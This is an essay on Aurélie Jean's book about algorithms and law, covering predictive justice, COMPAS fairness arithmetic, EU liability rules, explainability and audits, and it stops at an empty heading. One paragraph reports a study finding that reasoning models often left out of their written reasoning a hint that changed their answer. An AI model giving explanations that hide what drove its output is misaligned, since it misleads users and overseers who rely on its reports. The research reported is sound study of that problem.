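# Aurélie Jean's "Les algorithmes font-ils la loi ?": algorithms, law and regulation

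## The book, its author and its reception

*Les algorithmes font-ils la loi ?* (2021) is an essay by Aurélie Jean, a French computational scientist and entrepreneur, about how algorithms affect the law and what power the law has over them. An algorithm is a sequence of operations, usually run on a computer, that answers a question or carries out a task. The title translates as "Do algorithms make the law?", but *faire la loi* is also a French idiom for being in charge. According to the publisher's summary, Jean argues that algorithms cannot really make the law, but that they influence it and now shape how people practise it.

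According to the publisher, the book addresses three questions: how people conceive and apply the law in a time of algorithms, how the judicial system uses algorithms, and whether anyone can really regulate them. The first covers lawmaking as well as judging, since the publisher includes legislation among the activities that algorithms already assist. Jean thinks algorithms can help those who make and apply the law to treat everyone equally if people master them, but that using them badly endangers the law's principles of transparency and fairness. She proposes to "tame" algorithms rather than regulate them, through flexible laws that anticipate technical change, and she wants the transparency expected of justice to extend to algorithms too.

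The Paris publisher Éditions de l'Observatoire released the book in October 2021. It is 221 pages long and has a glossary, which suggests that Jean expected readers without technical training. The publisher complains that few people understand algorithms, and that political leaders, members of parliament and lawyers often don't either, with some even adding to the confusion. The book is therefore meant for lawmakers and lawyers as well as the general public. Librarians have filed it under law, with "predictive justice" as its first subject heading, a term for the use of statistical tools to estimate court outcomes, damages or the risk of reoffending. This account of the book is based on the publisher's summary, a bookseller's notice and Jean's descriptions of it in interviews.

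### The author and her interests

Jean came to the law from engineering. She earned a doctorate in the mechanics of soft materials at the engineering school Mines Paris – PSL in 2009, according to the school's announcement *Interview with Aurélie Jean* (2024). *La femme et la machine*, by the literary scholar Diana Mistreanu, quotes a passage in which Jean describes an algorithm she developed to model the shape of carbon particles in rubber, to understand why rubber is elastic.

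She then moved to medicine. From 2009 to 2016, she used computer models to study brain injury and heart tissue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pennsylvania State University, according to *Aurélie Jean*, a profile by Oxford's Saïd Business School. In BNP Paribas Personal Finance's *Transcription OTW* (2026), a podcast transcript, she recalled that the heart project aimed to grow muscle in the laboratory that could one day replace tissue damaged by a heart attack, and that calculation made the research faster than laboratory tests alone. The brain injury project estimated a person's risk of injury from the kind of blow to the head. She then spent two years as a software developer at Bloomberg, and in 2016 she founded In Silico Veritas, an agency that develops algorithms and advises clients on them.

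Jean had been writing for the general public for some years before she turned to courts and legislation. Project Syndicate's *Aurélie Jean* lists an April 2019 column, "Who Should Decide How Algorithms Decide?", written with Mark Esposito and others. Her first popular book, *De l'autre côté de la machine*, part memoir and part primer, came out the same year and appeared in mass-market paperback in 2020. Mistreanu identifies algorithmic bias as one of its major themes and quotes Jean as insisting that an algorithm has no consciousness and no autonomy. In the same book, Jean warned that everyday verbs such as "learn", "decide" and "listen" lead people to treat algorithms as beings that can reason and therefore bear responsibility. In the 2021 book she puts this idea in legal terms, saying that an algorithm has no legal personality before a court. Her complaint about ill-informed politicians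 also goes back to 2019, when she criticised the members of the US Congress who had questioned Mark Zuckerberg.

Jean also has a commercial interest in AI. In 2021, the year the book was published, she co-founded DPEEX, a start-up that applies AI to breast cancer, according to Saïd Business School. Bologna Business School's *Aurelie Jean* lists her as the current co-chief executive of Infra, apparently the same venture under a later name, and adds that she runs two companies, invests in several others and sits on their boards. Infra's models examine ordinary mammograms for faint signs of cancer not yet visible on the image, and for the risk of heart disease.

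This gives her first-hand knowledge of how people build and test such systems, but also a stake in the rules. In an October 2021 interview with the French weekly *La Vie*, she said it would be a pity to do without algorithms that nobody can fully explain, such as those that detect brain tumours (de Maupeou, 2021). She also opposed slowing innovation down. As the founder of a medical AI company, she gains from both positions. Yet in the same interview she wanted the law to impose tests and explainability calculations, which would require time and money from a company like hers, though they might also bring clients to her other company, a consulting agency. By her own account, she has turned work down on ethical grounds: she refuses to work on autonomous weapons, and once declined data from animal experiments carried out without an ethical framework. Her views on bans and delays still need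 support from people with a smaller stake in the rules.

### Explicit and learned algorithms

Much of the argument depends on a distinction that Jean explained to de Maupeou. People know the logic of some algorithms because they wrote it down, while other algorithms acquire their logic through training on data, and it stays implicit. A bank can use either kind to decide on a loan.

Suppose first that the bank's staff write the rules. The bank refuses a loan if the repayments would take more than a third of the applicant's income or if the applicant has missed a payment in the past two years. Otherwise it grants the loan. These rules are an explicit algorithm. A rejected applicant can ask which rule applied, and a judge can ask whether that rule is lawful.

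The bank could also start from its archive. Say it holds 50,000 old files, each with the applicant's income, debts and years in the current job, together with the decision that the staff took. A programmer chooses a general formula, in the simplest case a weighted sum:

score = *a* × income − *b* × debts + *c* × years in the job

A computer then searches for the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that bring the scores as close as possible to the old decisions, high where the staff said yes and low where they said no. This search is called training, and it produces a learned algorithm whose weights nobody wrote by hand. Jean described the procedure to BNP Paribas Personal Finance in more general terms, as an optimisation calculation that uses training data to find a model's parameters. She noted that large language models can have trillions of parameters.

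The size of a learned model affects how easily a loan officer can explain its decisions. The officer can still see that an applicant failed because of debts when the model has three weights, but if it has millions of weights acting on one another, the officer can see the numbers without finding a reason to give the applicant. Learned models are often unreadable, but small ones can be readable, and a rulebook of ten thousand hand-written conditions could be as hard to follow as a large learned model.

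If the bank's staff used to turn women down more readily than men with the same finances, the weights that best fit the old files will repeat those refusals. Deleting the applicant's sex from the files may not fix this, because years in the job can carry some of the same information if more women than men have interrupted their careers to raise children. The result is algorithmic bias, a systematic error that disadvantages a group. It comes partly from the data and partly from a design choice, since the programmer could have trained the algorithm on whether borrowers repaid instead of on what the staff decided. This bias can arise without anyone intending it. Jean spoke to de Maupeou of "collateral damage" from algorithms that their makers meant to be useful to as many people as possible, and cited lending and recruitment algorithms that critics had denounced as unfavourable to women.

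Explainability is the degree to which people can recover the logic behind an algorithm's outputs and describe it to others. An applicant rejected by a bank's algorithm would want to know which facts counted against her and what would have changed the outcome, while the bank would want to know whether the algorithm relies on something it should not. Jean told Preligens (2021), a French maker of AI software for defence, that explainability is "one of the pillars of the book". She wants companies to gain as much control as they can over the logic of their algorithms, even if only partial, so that they can anticipate errors and discrimination. The book introduces methods for doing so before, during and after training.

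Explaining a decision does not make it fair, since the bank in the example might fully explain every refusal and still refuse too many women. In *Qualité, équité, transparence, vérification et explicabilité des décisions algorithmiques*, the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul treats quality, fairness, transparency and explainability as separate aspects of decisions made by software in fields such as banking and justice.

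### How readers received the book

Most of the public record of the book comes from Jean's own interviews and talks. De Maupeou's interview with her ran in *La Vie* on 8 October 2021, and a Brazilian university institute published it in Portuguese a week later. On 28 October Jean gave a lecture with the same title as the book to master's students at Sorbonne University's AI centre, opening a monthly series, according to SCAI's *Do algorithms make the law?* (2021). Preligens published a three-question interview with her on its blog on 2 November. In April 2022 a business site carried The Agility Effect's *Algorithms are neither good nor bad, they're what we make them*, which mentions the book mainly to introduce Jean before questions about digital transformation and women in engineering.

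On these occasions the author presents her work and nobody assesses it. De Maupeou came closest to doing so when she asked whether some eminently human fields, such as justice, should be closed to algorithms, and whether Jean, in urging citizens to understand the algorithms they use, mistook a political problem for an individual one. Jean answered the first question by distinguishing between uses. On the second, she mostly discussed the benefits of understanding, and added that most large technology companies make too little effort to explain their tools. This does not resolve the objection, because a borrower who understands how algorithms are trained still cannot inspect the weights of the bank's model.

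No signed review, prize, sales figure or citation by a legal scholar has come to light for the book. The French defence ministry's digital library lists it. Les libraires' *Les algorithmes font-ils la loi ?* (2021), a Canadian bookseller's notice, gives 11 November 2021 as the release date, probably for the Canadian market, and has no reader comments. Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Aurélie Jean*, a speaker's profile, calls her three nonfiction books on algorithms best-sellers but gives no sales figures.

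Jean's earlier work drew more attention, which is easy to credit mistakenly to the book on law. Numerico (2021), in *La discriminazione inevitabile di un sistema ristretto di potere*, reviewed the Italian translation of *De l'autre côté de la machine* (2019) in March 2021, seven months before the book on law appeared. Mistreanu's article also concerns the 2019 book. The French computing society made Jean an honorary member in 2020, and she spoke of helping everyone to understand computer science better in her note of thanks in *Membres d'honneur 2020* (Jean, 2020).

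In the absence of reviews, a browsing reader had only two short commercial descriptions, which disagree about regulation. The publisher describes Jean as taming algorithms rather than regulating them, while the bookseller Les libraires reports that she considers worldwide regulation essential, a point missing from the publisher's version. Both mention flexible, anticipatory laws in almost the same French words, so one probably borrowed from the other or both drew on a common text.

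Jean's own statements reduce the conflict. She told Preligens that nobody can regulate an algorithm as such, because often nobody can fully evaluate it, but that the law can and should regulate how people develop, test and use it. She calls such rules and practices algorithmic governance. She also told de Maupeou that self-regulation by the industry had failed. "Tame" is therefore misleading if it suggests that she wants companies left alone. "Worldwide" has weaker support. The nearest she came to it with Preligens was to praise the influence abroad of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which she credited with shaping California's privacy law. That influence is far from a common rule for the world.

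The two descriptions also differ on predictive justice. The publisher presents both the dangers of algorithms in the courts and their promise of equal treatment, while the bookseller mentions only a warning about software that predicts crimes and offences. Jean told de Maupeou that it was dangerous to use an algorithm to predict where crimes will happen and who will commit them, partly because a judge cannot in practice confirm or reject what the algorithm suggests. But she found it an interesting idea to estimate compensation for bodily injury by algorithm, as the French government's DataJust programme set out to do, provided that the judge made the final decision.

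## Do algorithms make the law, and who answers for them?

Jean begins her answer to the title's question with legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties and to appear in court. Humans have it, and so do companies, which can own property and pay damages. Algorithms do not, and according to the publisher, Jean treats this as the one certain point in the debate. This fits her remark, which The Agility Effect used as a headline, that algorithms are what people make them. People choose the data, the formula and the use, so by her argument they must also answer for the result.

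This is right as a description of current law. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most advanced autonomous robots, but no such status became EU law. An injured person therefore cannot sue the software, but that doesn't settle which of the people behind it she should sue. Nor does it show that algorithms cannot make law, since a custom cannot be sued either, and French textbooks generally list custom as one of three sources of law, alongside statute and case law.

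### A dispute about the word "law"

In *Le coup de data permanent*, a 2017 article for the *Revue des droits et libertés fondamentaux*, the jurist Boris Barraud argued that algorithms already produce norms, and even law, outside the state. He defines a norm as a model of conduct, which may impose, permit, advise or forbid. By that definition, a list of search results is a norm because it steers users towards some pages and away from others. Barraud also draws on pragmatic theories of law, in which whether people follow a rule matters more than who issued it. People follow rankings and recommendations every day, often without noticing, so by this test a platform's rules may have a better claim to be law than a copyright statute that everyone ignores.

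Some of his examples are stronger than others. A change in Google's ranking can ruin an online shop, but a new motorway can do similar harm by taking traffic away from a village, and a motorway is not a law. Facebook's ban on nudity, which its software applied even to Courbet's painting *L'Origine du monde*, looks more like legislation because it is a general rule with a penalty. Modria, a program that settled nearly 30 million small disputes a year for eBay without human intervention, is the closest to a court.

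Barraud admits that he uses "law" broadly, as an analogy meant to provoke the reader, so he and Jean disagree less than it seems. Jean is right that algorithms only influence the law if law means rules that public authorities adopt and courts enforce. Barraud is right that algorithms make law if the word covers any rule that effectively governs conduct, but then advice to buy a novel counts as law, just as the prohibition of theft does. More important for responsibility, he agrees with Jean that entrepreneurs, engineers and executives shape every algorithm. When Facebook's filter blocks a painting, the software is therefore applying a rule that the company made.

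Algorithms might also change the law from inside the courts. Jean touched on this in *Mécanisme d'une justice algorithmisée* (2021), a paper written with Victor Storchan and Adrien Basdevant for the think tank Fondation Jean-Jaurès. The paper cites the legal scholar Hervé Croze, who had warned of a "factualisation" of law. In the textbook account, a judge starts from a legal rule, places the facts under it and deduces the result. For a road accident victim, a prediction tool instead uses the legal rule as one more piece of data, alongside age, occupation and degree of injury, to find similar cases and report what courts awarded.

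Camille Bordere, in *Les algorithmes rêvent-ils d'un droit factualisé ?*, doubts that this changes the law. Bordere examined 431 French writings on such tools, published up to June 2022, and found the argument that they factualise the law in 42% of the academic texts but only 15% of those by practitioners. Trial courts have always decided largely on the facts, and the deductive reasoning taught in textbooks describes, at most, how supreme courts reason. Bordere concludes that the tools threaten how professors think about the law more than how judges apply it. That supports Jean's milder word, "influence". But a study of what lawyers write cannot measure how much judges' decisions change once they use the tools.

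### Damages estimates and crime forecasts

The size of that influence matters for Jean's distinction between damages estimates and crime forecasts in her interview with de Maupeou. She accepted DataJust, as long as the judge decided, because it could even out geographical differences in awards. She objected to crime forecasts, citing the risk of bias and the judge's inability to check them.

French experience with forecasting crime locations gives her some support. A speaker in a Council of Europe transcript described a gendarmerie program that used six years of data on burglaries and vehicle damage to forecast where the next ones would happen. In early results, the forecasts were right for 83 to 85% of burglary locations, but crime did not fall significantly. Such forecasts may also raise their own hit rate, because officers record more offences on streets they patrol, and those records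 are used in the next forecast. The EU's AI Act has since banned predicting an individual's risk of offending from profiling alone.

DataJust began with a decree of 27 March 2020, which let the justice ministry process personal data from court decisions for two years. In its reply to *Décret « DataJust » du 27 mars 2020*, a written question from the deputy O'Petit, the ministry said it wanted to find out whether it could build an indicative scale for harms such as pain and disfigurement. Lawyers and insurers already used various unofficial scales. Judges would remain independent, and releasing the scale to the public would require a second decree.

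Critics feared that an indicative scale would become a fixed tariff. A Sénat question, *Publication du décret n° 2020-356 portant création du traitement DataJust* (2020), cited a 2014 ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, that compensation must match the harm and cannot be a flat rate. The digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net (2021) challenged the decree before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. The court dismissed the case on 30 December 2021, according to *Artificial intelligence in French personal injury claims*, a note by the law firm Weightmans. The judges found the data collection proportionate and stressed that the project was still an experiment.

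Two weeks later the ministry abandoned DataJust. The trade publication ActuIA, citing the magazine *Acteurs Publics*, dates the decision to 13 January 2022. In *Justice prédictive DataJust*, a question to the minister, Hetzel (2022) asked why the experiment had ended and how much it had cost. In March another deputy, Degois (2022), was still asking how the work was progressing, in *Avancée du développement de DataJust*. Both questions lapsed on 21 June 2022, when the deputies' term ended.

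On the same day, ministry officials used a set of slides, Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau's *DataJust* (2022), to explain to specialists in injury law what had gone wrong. The team had collected decisions from 2017 to 2019. Six lawyers annotated them, and a data scientist developed software to extract the types of harm, the sums the parties claimed and offered, and the sums the judge awarded. Some decisions lacked the victim's date of birth, and others compensated kinds of harm missing from the standard French list.

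A more serious difficulty was that the sum a victim receives can differ from the value the court puts on the injury. Suppose a court values a victim's pain at €20,000 but finds her half responsible for the accident, so she receives €10,000. A program that records €10,000 will undervalue the next victim's pain. The team chose to correct such amounts by hand. The officials concluded that heavy human supervision was still essential, that each decision contained many parameters while the number of decisions was limited, and that existing techniques could not guarantee fully reliable results.

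A judge can still check a damages estimate better than a crime forecast, up to a point. The case file contains medical evidence, both sides argue about the figure, and the judge can read the earlier decisions behind the estimate if the tool lists them. There is no comparable evidence for a burglary predicted for next month. And if a judge jails a man because of a high risk score, nobody will learn whether he would have reoffended if free. But a judge can't see the €10,000 mistake in a finished estimate of, say, €8,000 to €14,000. DataJust had six lawyers to look for such mistakes, while a judge with a full day of hearings has to look for them alone.

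Judges may also follow a number simply because it is there. Barraud expects lawyers to accept suggestions from tools they don't understand, and Bordere found a similar fear for judges' impartiality in 71% of the academic texts, though that figure only measures how often scholars voice the worry. *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence* (Licoppe and Dumoulin, 2019) offers more direct evidence, from fieldwork on a French test of a prediction tool. The judges already worked with scales and templates, so an algorithmic scale is less new than its critics suggest, but the tool still put their independence under strain. Jean's condition that the judge decides therefore means little unless the judge can see the cases behind the figure and has time to depart from it.

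Private companies still sell similar estimates since DataJust ended, and Weightmans names one called Quantum. *Standard humain ou standardisation algorithmique de l'évaluation du dommage corporel ?* (Petitprez and Bigot) describes how such tools automatically analyse past rulings and calculate a likely range for each type of harm. The market has grown enough to prompt a research report on its regulation, *Quelle régulation du marché pour des outils de justice prévisionnelle* (Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues, 2025). The courts seem less eager. When the Cour de cassation reviewed its own possible uses of AI in 2025, it did not identify decision support as a need, according to Vie publique's *IA et justice* (2025).

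### COMPAS and the meaning of equal treatment

Jean's hope that algorithms can help the courts treat everyone equally depends on what equal treatment means. For DataJust, it meant awarding similar sums for similar injuries in Lille and Marseille, and an accurate scale could plausibly help with that. Equal treatment is much harder to define for COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

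The company Northpointe, now Equivant, created the COMPAS program in 1999. According to *COMPAS*, a 2022 student paper at Mines Paris by Bidou, Hillebrand and colleagues, the program draws on a person's criminal record and a questionnaire. The questions include how many of the person's friends have been arrested and how often the person feels bored. The program weighs 137 criteria and produces a score of up to 10.

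In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis after a shooting in which he denied any part. The trial court consulted his COMPAS score and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that the use of the program had denied him due process, partly because its formula was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in July 2016, reasoning that the trial judge would have passed the same sentence without the score. It let judges keep consulting COMPAS, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. This safeguard is much the same as Jean's, and Loomis's case shows that it is weak, because a judge can say that the score made no difference and a defendant who cannot see the formula can do little to dispute this.

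Two months before that ruling, Julia Angwin and three colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (2016). They obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and followed thousands of them for two years to see who faced new charges. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, the program had rated 47.7% of white defendants as low risk, against 28.0% of Black defendants. The vendor replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure, and that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

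Both sides can be right about the same tool. In an invented example, a program assesses two groups of 100 people. It flags 80 people in group A and 20 in group B as dangerous. Later, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who reoffend | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Unflagged people who reoffend | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
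| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Reoffenders missed | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, a 60% risk, so the program meets the vendor's standard, which statisticians call calibration. Yet a harmless person in group A is more than six times as likely to get a flag as a harmless person in group B, and that is ProPublica's complaint. The gap follows from the arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends and *f* the share that the program flags. If 60% of flagged people and 10% of the others reoffend, then

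*p* = 0.6*f* + 0.1(1 − *f*), so *f* = 2*p* − 0.2

The share of non-reoffenders who are flagged is 0.4*f* / (1 − *p*), which rises with *p*. If the two groups reoffend at different rates, their error rates must differ too. The designers could demand stronger evidence before flagging someone in group A, but a flag would then mean a higher risk in group A than in group B. Two people with the same risk could be treated differently because of their group.

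Bidou and colleagues cite a result by the criminologist Richard Berk and others that no imperfect tool can satisfy both standards when groups reoffend at different rates. They also interviewed a legal researcher who favoured checking calibration in smaller groups as well, such as those defined by both race and sex. That would make the scores more trustworthy without equalising the errors. Technical mastery cannot remove the choice between the two standards, and Berk and his co-authors leave that choice to the political process.

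The same arithmetic applies to a human judge who sorts defendants into dangerous and harmless. With an algorithm, outsiders can at least count the errors, as ProPublica did, which is a point in Jean's favour. But the count depends on police records. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely, more of its residents will appear to reoffend, and AI for Humanity, France's national AI strategy, included a warning that COMPAS could reproduce prejudices in this way. A legislature or a court has to say which kind of equality the law protects before anyone can tell whether a risk score secures it.

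### Who pays for a design fault

Even if people answer for algorithms, a victim must still work out which person is responsible. Suppose a hospital buys software that detects tumours, and it misses a patient's tumour because the developer trained it on too few scans of dense breast tissue. The developer chose the data, the seller advertised the product as suitable for every patient, and the hospital stopped having a radiologist do a second reading. Under ordinary fault rules, the patient must prove that one of them was careless and that the carelessness harmed her, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain how the software works.

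The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive places liability for physical harm first on the developer. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or remotely, and the developer as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. The patient must prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. A seller is liable mainly if it fails to name the manufacturer or its own supplier when the victim asks. The directive doesn't cover the hospital unless it substantially modifies the software, so national law governs its decision to drop the second reading. A company like Jean's Infra, with its mammogram models, would be in the developer's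 position for anything it sold in the EU.

The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and France has until that date to transpose them into national law. Older products remain under the French rules based on a 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, so it does not help a woman denied a loan by a biased algorithm or a defendant given a wrongly high risk score. A companion proposal of 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue developers and users for fault by giving claimants access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The rejected borrower can still sue the bank under discrimination law. A litigant in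 France who suffers from a judge's reliance on a bad estimate can appeal, but the state generally pays compensation only for gross fault or a denial of justice. Both would find it easier to pursue the user of the algorithm than the developer, even where the developer made the mistake.

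## Can explanation and testing make algorithms accountable?

A borrower can sue her bank over an unfair refusal only after the harm is done. Jean wants companies to find the fault before they use the algorithm. She told Preligens that, since often nobody can fully evaluate an algorithm, the law should govern how people develop, test and use it. In practice, companies would have to calculate explanations and test algorithms before using them. She told de Maupeou that this testing would be like drug companies' testing of medicines.

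Jean had in mind a failure from September 2021, when Facebook users who had watched videos of Black people reported a prompt asking whether they wanted to keep seeing "videos about primates". Testing the software on varied videos could have caught this even if nobody understood how it sorted images. Jean also argued that tests would not slow development, because companies would spend less time fixing errors that scandals had exposed.

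### Medicines and incomplete evaluation

The comparison with medicines supports Jean's demand for tests, but it undermines her claim that nobody can regulate something that can't be fully evaluated. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain only in the 1970s. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although researchers still debate how it works. Drug regulators nevertheless license particular products, using trial results to decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms for certain patients at a certain dose. Trials are incomplete too, since a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000. Regulators therefore collect reports after the launch and can withdraw the drug. When evaluation is incomplete, regulators have a reason to attach conditions to a product, but they can still rule on it.

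Jean's reasoning is stronger if regulating an algorithm means making rules about its formula, because no parliament can say which of a million weights are lawful. But an authority could forbid a bank from using a model that fails a test, and that decision would be about the algorithm itself.

Algorithms differ from medicines in ways that affect testing. Each tablet sold contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, but a company can quickly retrain its model and make earlier test results obsolete. In other respects, software is easier to test. A tester can submit the same loan application twice and change only the applicant's sex, while a drug trial can't change a single trait of a patient and keep everything else the same.

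A year and a half before the book appeared, Institut Montaigne's *Algorithmes* (2020), a report by a French think tank, made the same comparison but drew a different lesson. The think tank argued that trust has to come from tests, because understanding how an algorithm works does not guarantee that it is free of bias. Nobody can check whether a bank treats women fairly without knowing which applicants are women, so the think tank proposed collecting such sensitive data from a sample of users, strictly for testing. It also warned that making an algorithm fair often makes it worse at its original task. Jean leaves out these difficulties when she promises that tests will not slow anyone down.

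### Explanations before, during and after training

Jean did not tell Preligens which methods the book introduces for each stage of training, so the methods below are only illustrations, using the earlier bank example.

Before training a model, an analyst can study the data, for example by comparing men and women with similar finances in the old loan files. If the staff accepted 70% of the men and 50% of the women, she knows that a model trained on those files could reproduce the gap. She can also check how accurately years in the job predict an applicant's sex. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) found that research on explainable AI had so far neglected data, which supports Jean's decision to include this stage.

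During training, the programmer can push the model towards a form that people can read. One way is to take the error that training minimises and add a charge for using weights at all:

total = error + λ × (|*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*|)

The computer now minimises this total. A weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds, so a larger λ leaves fewer facts in the model. A model that began with 40 facts about each applicant might end with six, perhaps losing some accuracy.

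After training, the analyst can change the model's inputs and watch how the output responds. According to *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, an article from CNIL, the French data protection authority, a neural network can be explained only after training. By that standard, only Jean's last stage gives full explanations. Checking the data and simplifying the model can prevent errors, but a borrower who wants to know why the bank refused her a loan needs an explanation of the trained model.

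### When explanations disagree

Such accounts can conflict even for a very simple algorithm. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has heavy debts, and an applicant has done the first and has the second. One method removes one factor at a time and records whether the outcome changes. The bank would still refuse her for her debts if she hadn't missed a payment, and for the missed payment if she didn't have the debts. Each factor therefore scores 0, although together they are the whole reason for the refusal.

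Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, give another answer. The analyst starts with an applicant who has neither sign, adds the signs one by one in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. Here 1 means that adding the sign turns an acceptance into a refusal:

| Order of adding | Missed payment | Heavy debts |
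|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 1 | 0 |
| Heavy debts first | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ |

Both calculations are correct. Removing one sign shows what the applicant would gain by solving one problem, while Shapley values divide responsibility for the result among the signs.

The Shapley values can also mislead her. Suppose a more lenient bank refuses only people who have both signs. Whichever sign is added first changes nothing and the other brings the refusal, so each sign again averages ½. The values are the same at both banks, but the applicant has to solve both problems to get a loan from the strict bank and only one at the lenient bank. If the law only required banks to calculate an explanation, either bank could comply with figures that are no use to her. Jean's proposal, as she described it in the interviews, does not say what an explanation should enable its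 reader to do.

Larger models add approximation errors to this ambiguity. With 40 facts there are about a trillion combinations, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, argues that such methods only approximate a model's reasoning, and do so less reliably as models grow more complex. The CNIL article describes many of them as fragile or open to manipulation, and cites a 2024 theoretical result that some popular methods may, in certain cases, do no better than a random guess at what influenced the output. Jean told de Maupeou that the methods were improving day by day, and they may have been, but these later assessments suggest that they are still too unreliable for a legal duty to depend on them alone.

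A bank might hope to avoid the problem by using a language model that writes out its reasons in plain words. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested how far such reasons can be trusted. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages may be out of date, but the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

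Explanations can also make people less careful. In *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, Nannini reports the concern that explanations increase over-reliance on AI suggestions. A loan officer who reads a plausible reason for a refusal may see less need to open the file.

### Readable models, results and outside auditors

Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, argues that high-stakes decisions should use only models that people can read, rather than black boxes explained after the fact. She argues that any separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Simple models also often predict about as well as complex ones when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as loan files or criminal records. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately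 as COMPAS.

The French banking supervisor's *Tech Sprint Summary Report* (ACPR, 2024) describes avoiding black boxes as often ideal but out of reach in practice. This is plausible for mammograms, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Jean used the example of brain tumours to defend algorithms that nobody can fully explain, but a loan file is much more like Rudin's tables than like a scan. The law could require readable models for credit and sentencing unless a company proves that they are clearly less accurate, and still allow black boxes in radiology. Douglas would go further, allowing full automation only with readable models and never to predict what people will choose to do, such as default on a loan.

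Wareham, Romasanta and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI*, take nearly the opposite view. They cite the physicists who worked on the hydrogen bomb after the Second World War and used random numbers on ENIAC, an early computer, to simulate the movement of neutrons, which was too complex for the mathematics of the time. Theorists distrusted the results, and the programs were often too long to publish and hard to repeat elsewhere. The simulations still proved useful and suggested new theory. Wareham and colleagues conclude that regulators should not insist on understanding an algorithm before its release and should put more weight on checks afterwards. They counted only two articles out of 85 in the EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act that dealt with the period after release.

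This works well for tumour detection, because biopsies and later scans eventually show many of the mistakes. It works less well for lending, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A low average error rate also doesn't help a refused applicant who suspects a mistake in her own case.

Others would have outsiders check the algorithms. *Auditing AI* (2026), a short book by eleven authors, including computer scientists, a historian and a journalist, defines an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the main claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. Auditors often don't need to see inside the system, because they can feed it inputs and record the outputs. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), the book's co-author Danaé Metaxa describes an audit of what chatbots tell people about abortion law in the United States.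 The team compiled each state's law, then collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions that people might ask. The answers were about 78% accurate on average, but this ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont and was much lower in states with more restrictions.

No single user could have noticed that pattern. But an auditor cannot tell from accuracy figures alone what caused it, and might need the training data or the model's weights to find out. Diakopoulos (2026) adds in *Auditing AI Behavior* that some harms escape audits because they emerge slowly or are hard to measure. Audits also do not hold anyone to account by themselves, since they only produce information that somebody else must act on.

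The history of audits supports this. American Airlines built the booking system Sabre in 1960, and rival airlines later noticed that their flights were missing from its search results. They gathered evidence, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board investigated in 1983. It eventually banned such "display bias". Facebook took longer to change. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers discriminate in choosing who saw their advertisements, but the company settled with the US Justice Department only in 2022. It paid about $115,000 and had to remove the feature and accept regular independent audits.

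*Auditing AI* treats such cases as proof that audits protect fairness. In *Auditer l'IA*, a review of the book, Guillaud (2026) reads them as showing that audits are difficult and slow and bring little punishment for the companies caught, although nobody has found anything better. Guillaud also warns that audits could become the only means of regulating AI and lose their force through overuse. Guillaud's reading is more convincing, because both companies changed course only after a public authority with legal powers took up the evidence.

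Jean did not call for independent audits in either interview, or say who should check the results of the developers' own tests. This is an odd omission for someone who thinks self-regulation has failed. Her comparison with drug trials is also incomplete, since a drug company pays for its trials but a regulator examines the results and can refuse a licence. Diakopoulos suggests that when a product team reviews its own work, "evaluation" is a better word than "audit".

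Outside checks would fit easily into her scheme. Institut Montaigne thought it unrealistic for the state to vet every algorithm, but suggested that the state or a third party could audit those with a high impact on people's lives. Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require professional audits of data, models and deployment, a list close to Jean's development, testing and use. Since 2023, New York City has required companies that use AI tools in hiring to publish audit reports, though Metaxa says the law has many limitations.

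### The legal right to an explanation

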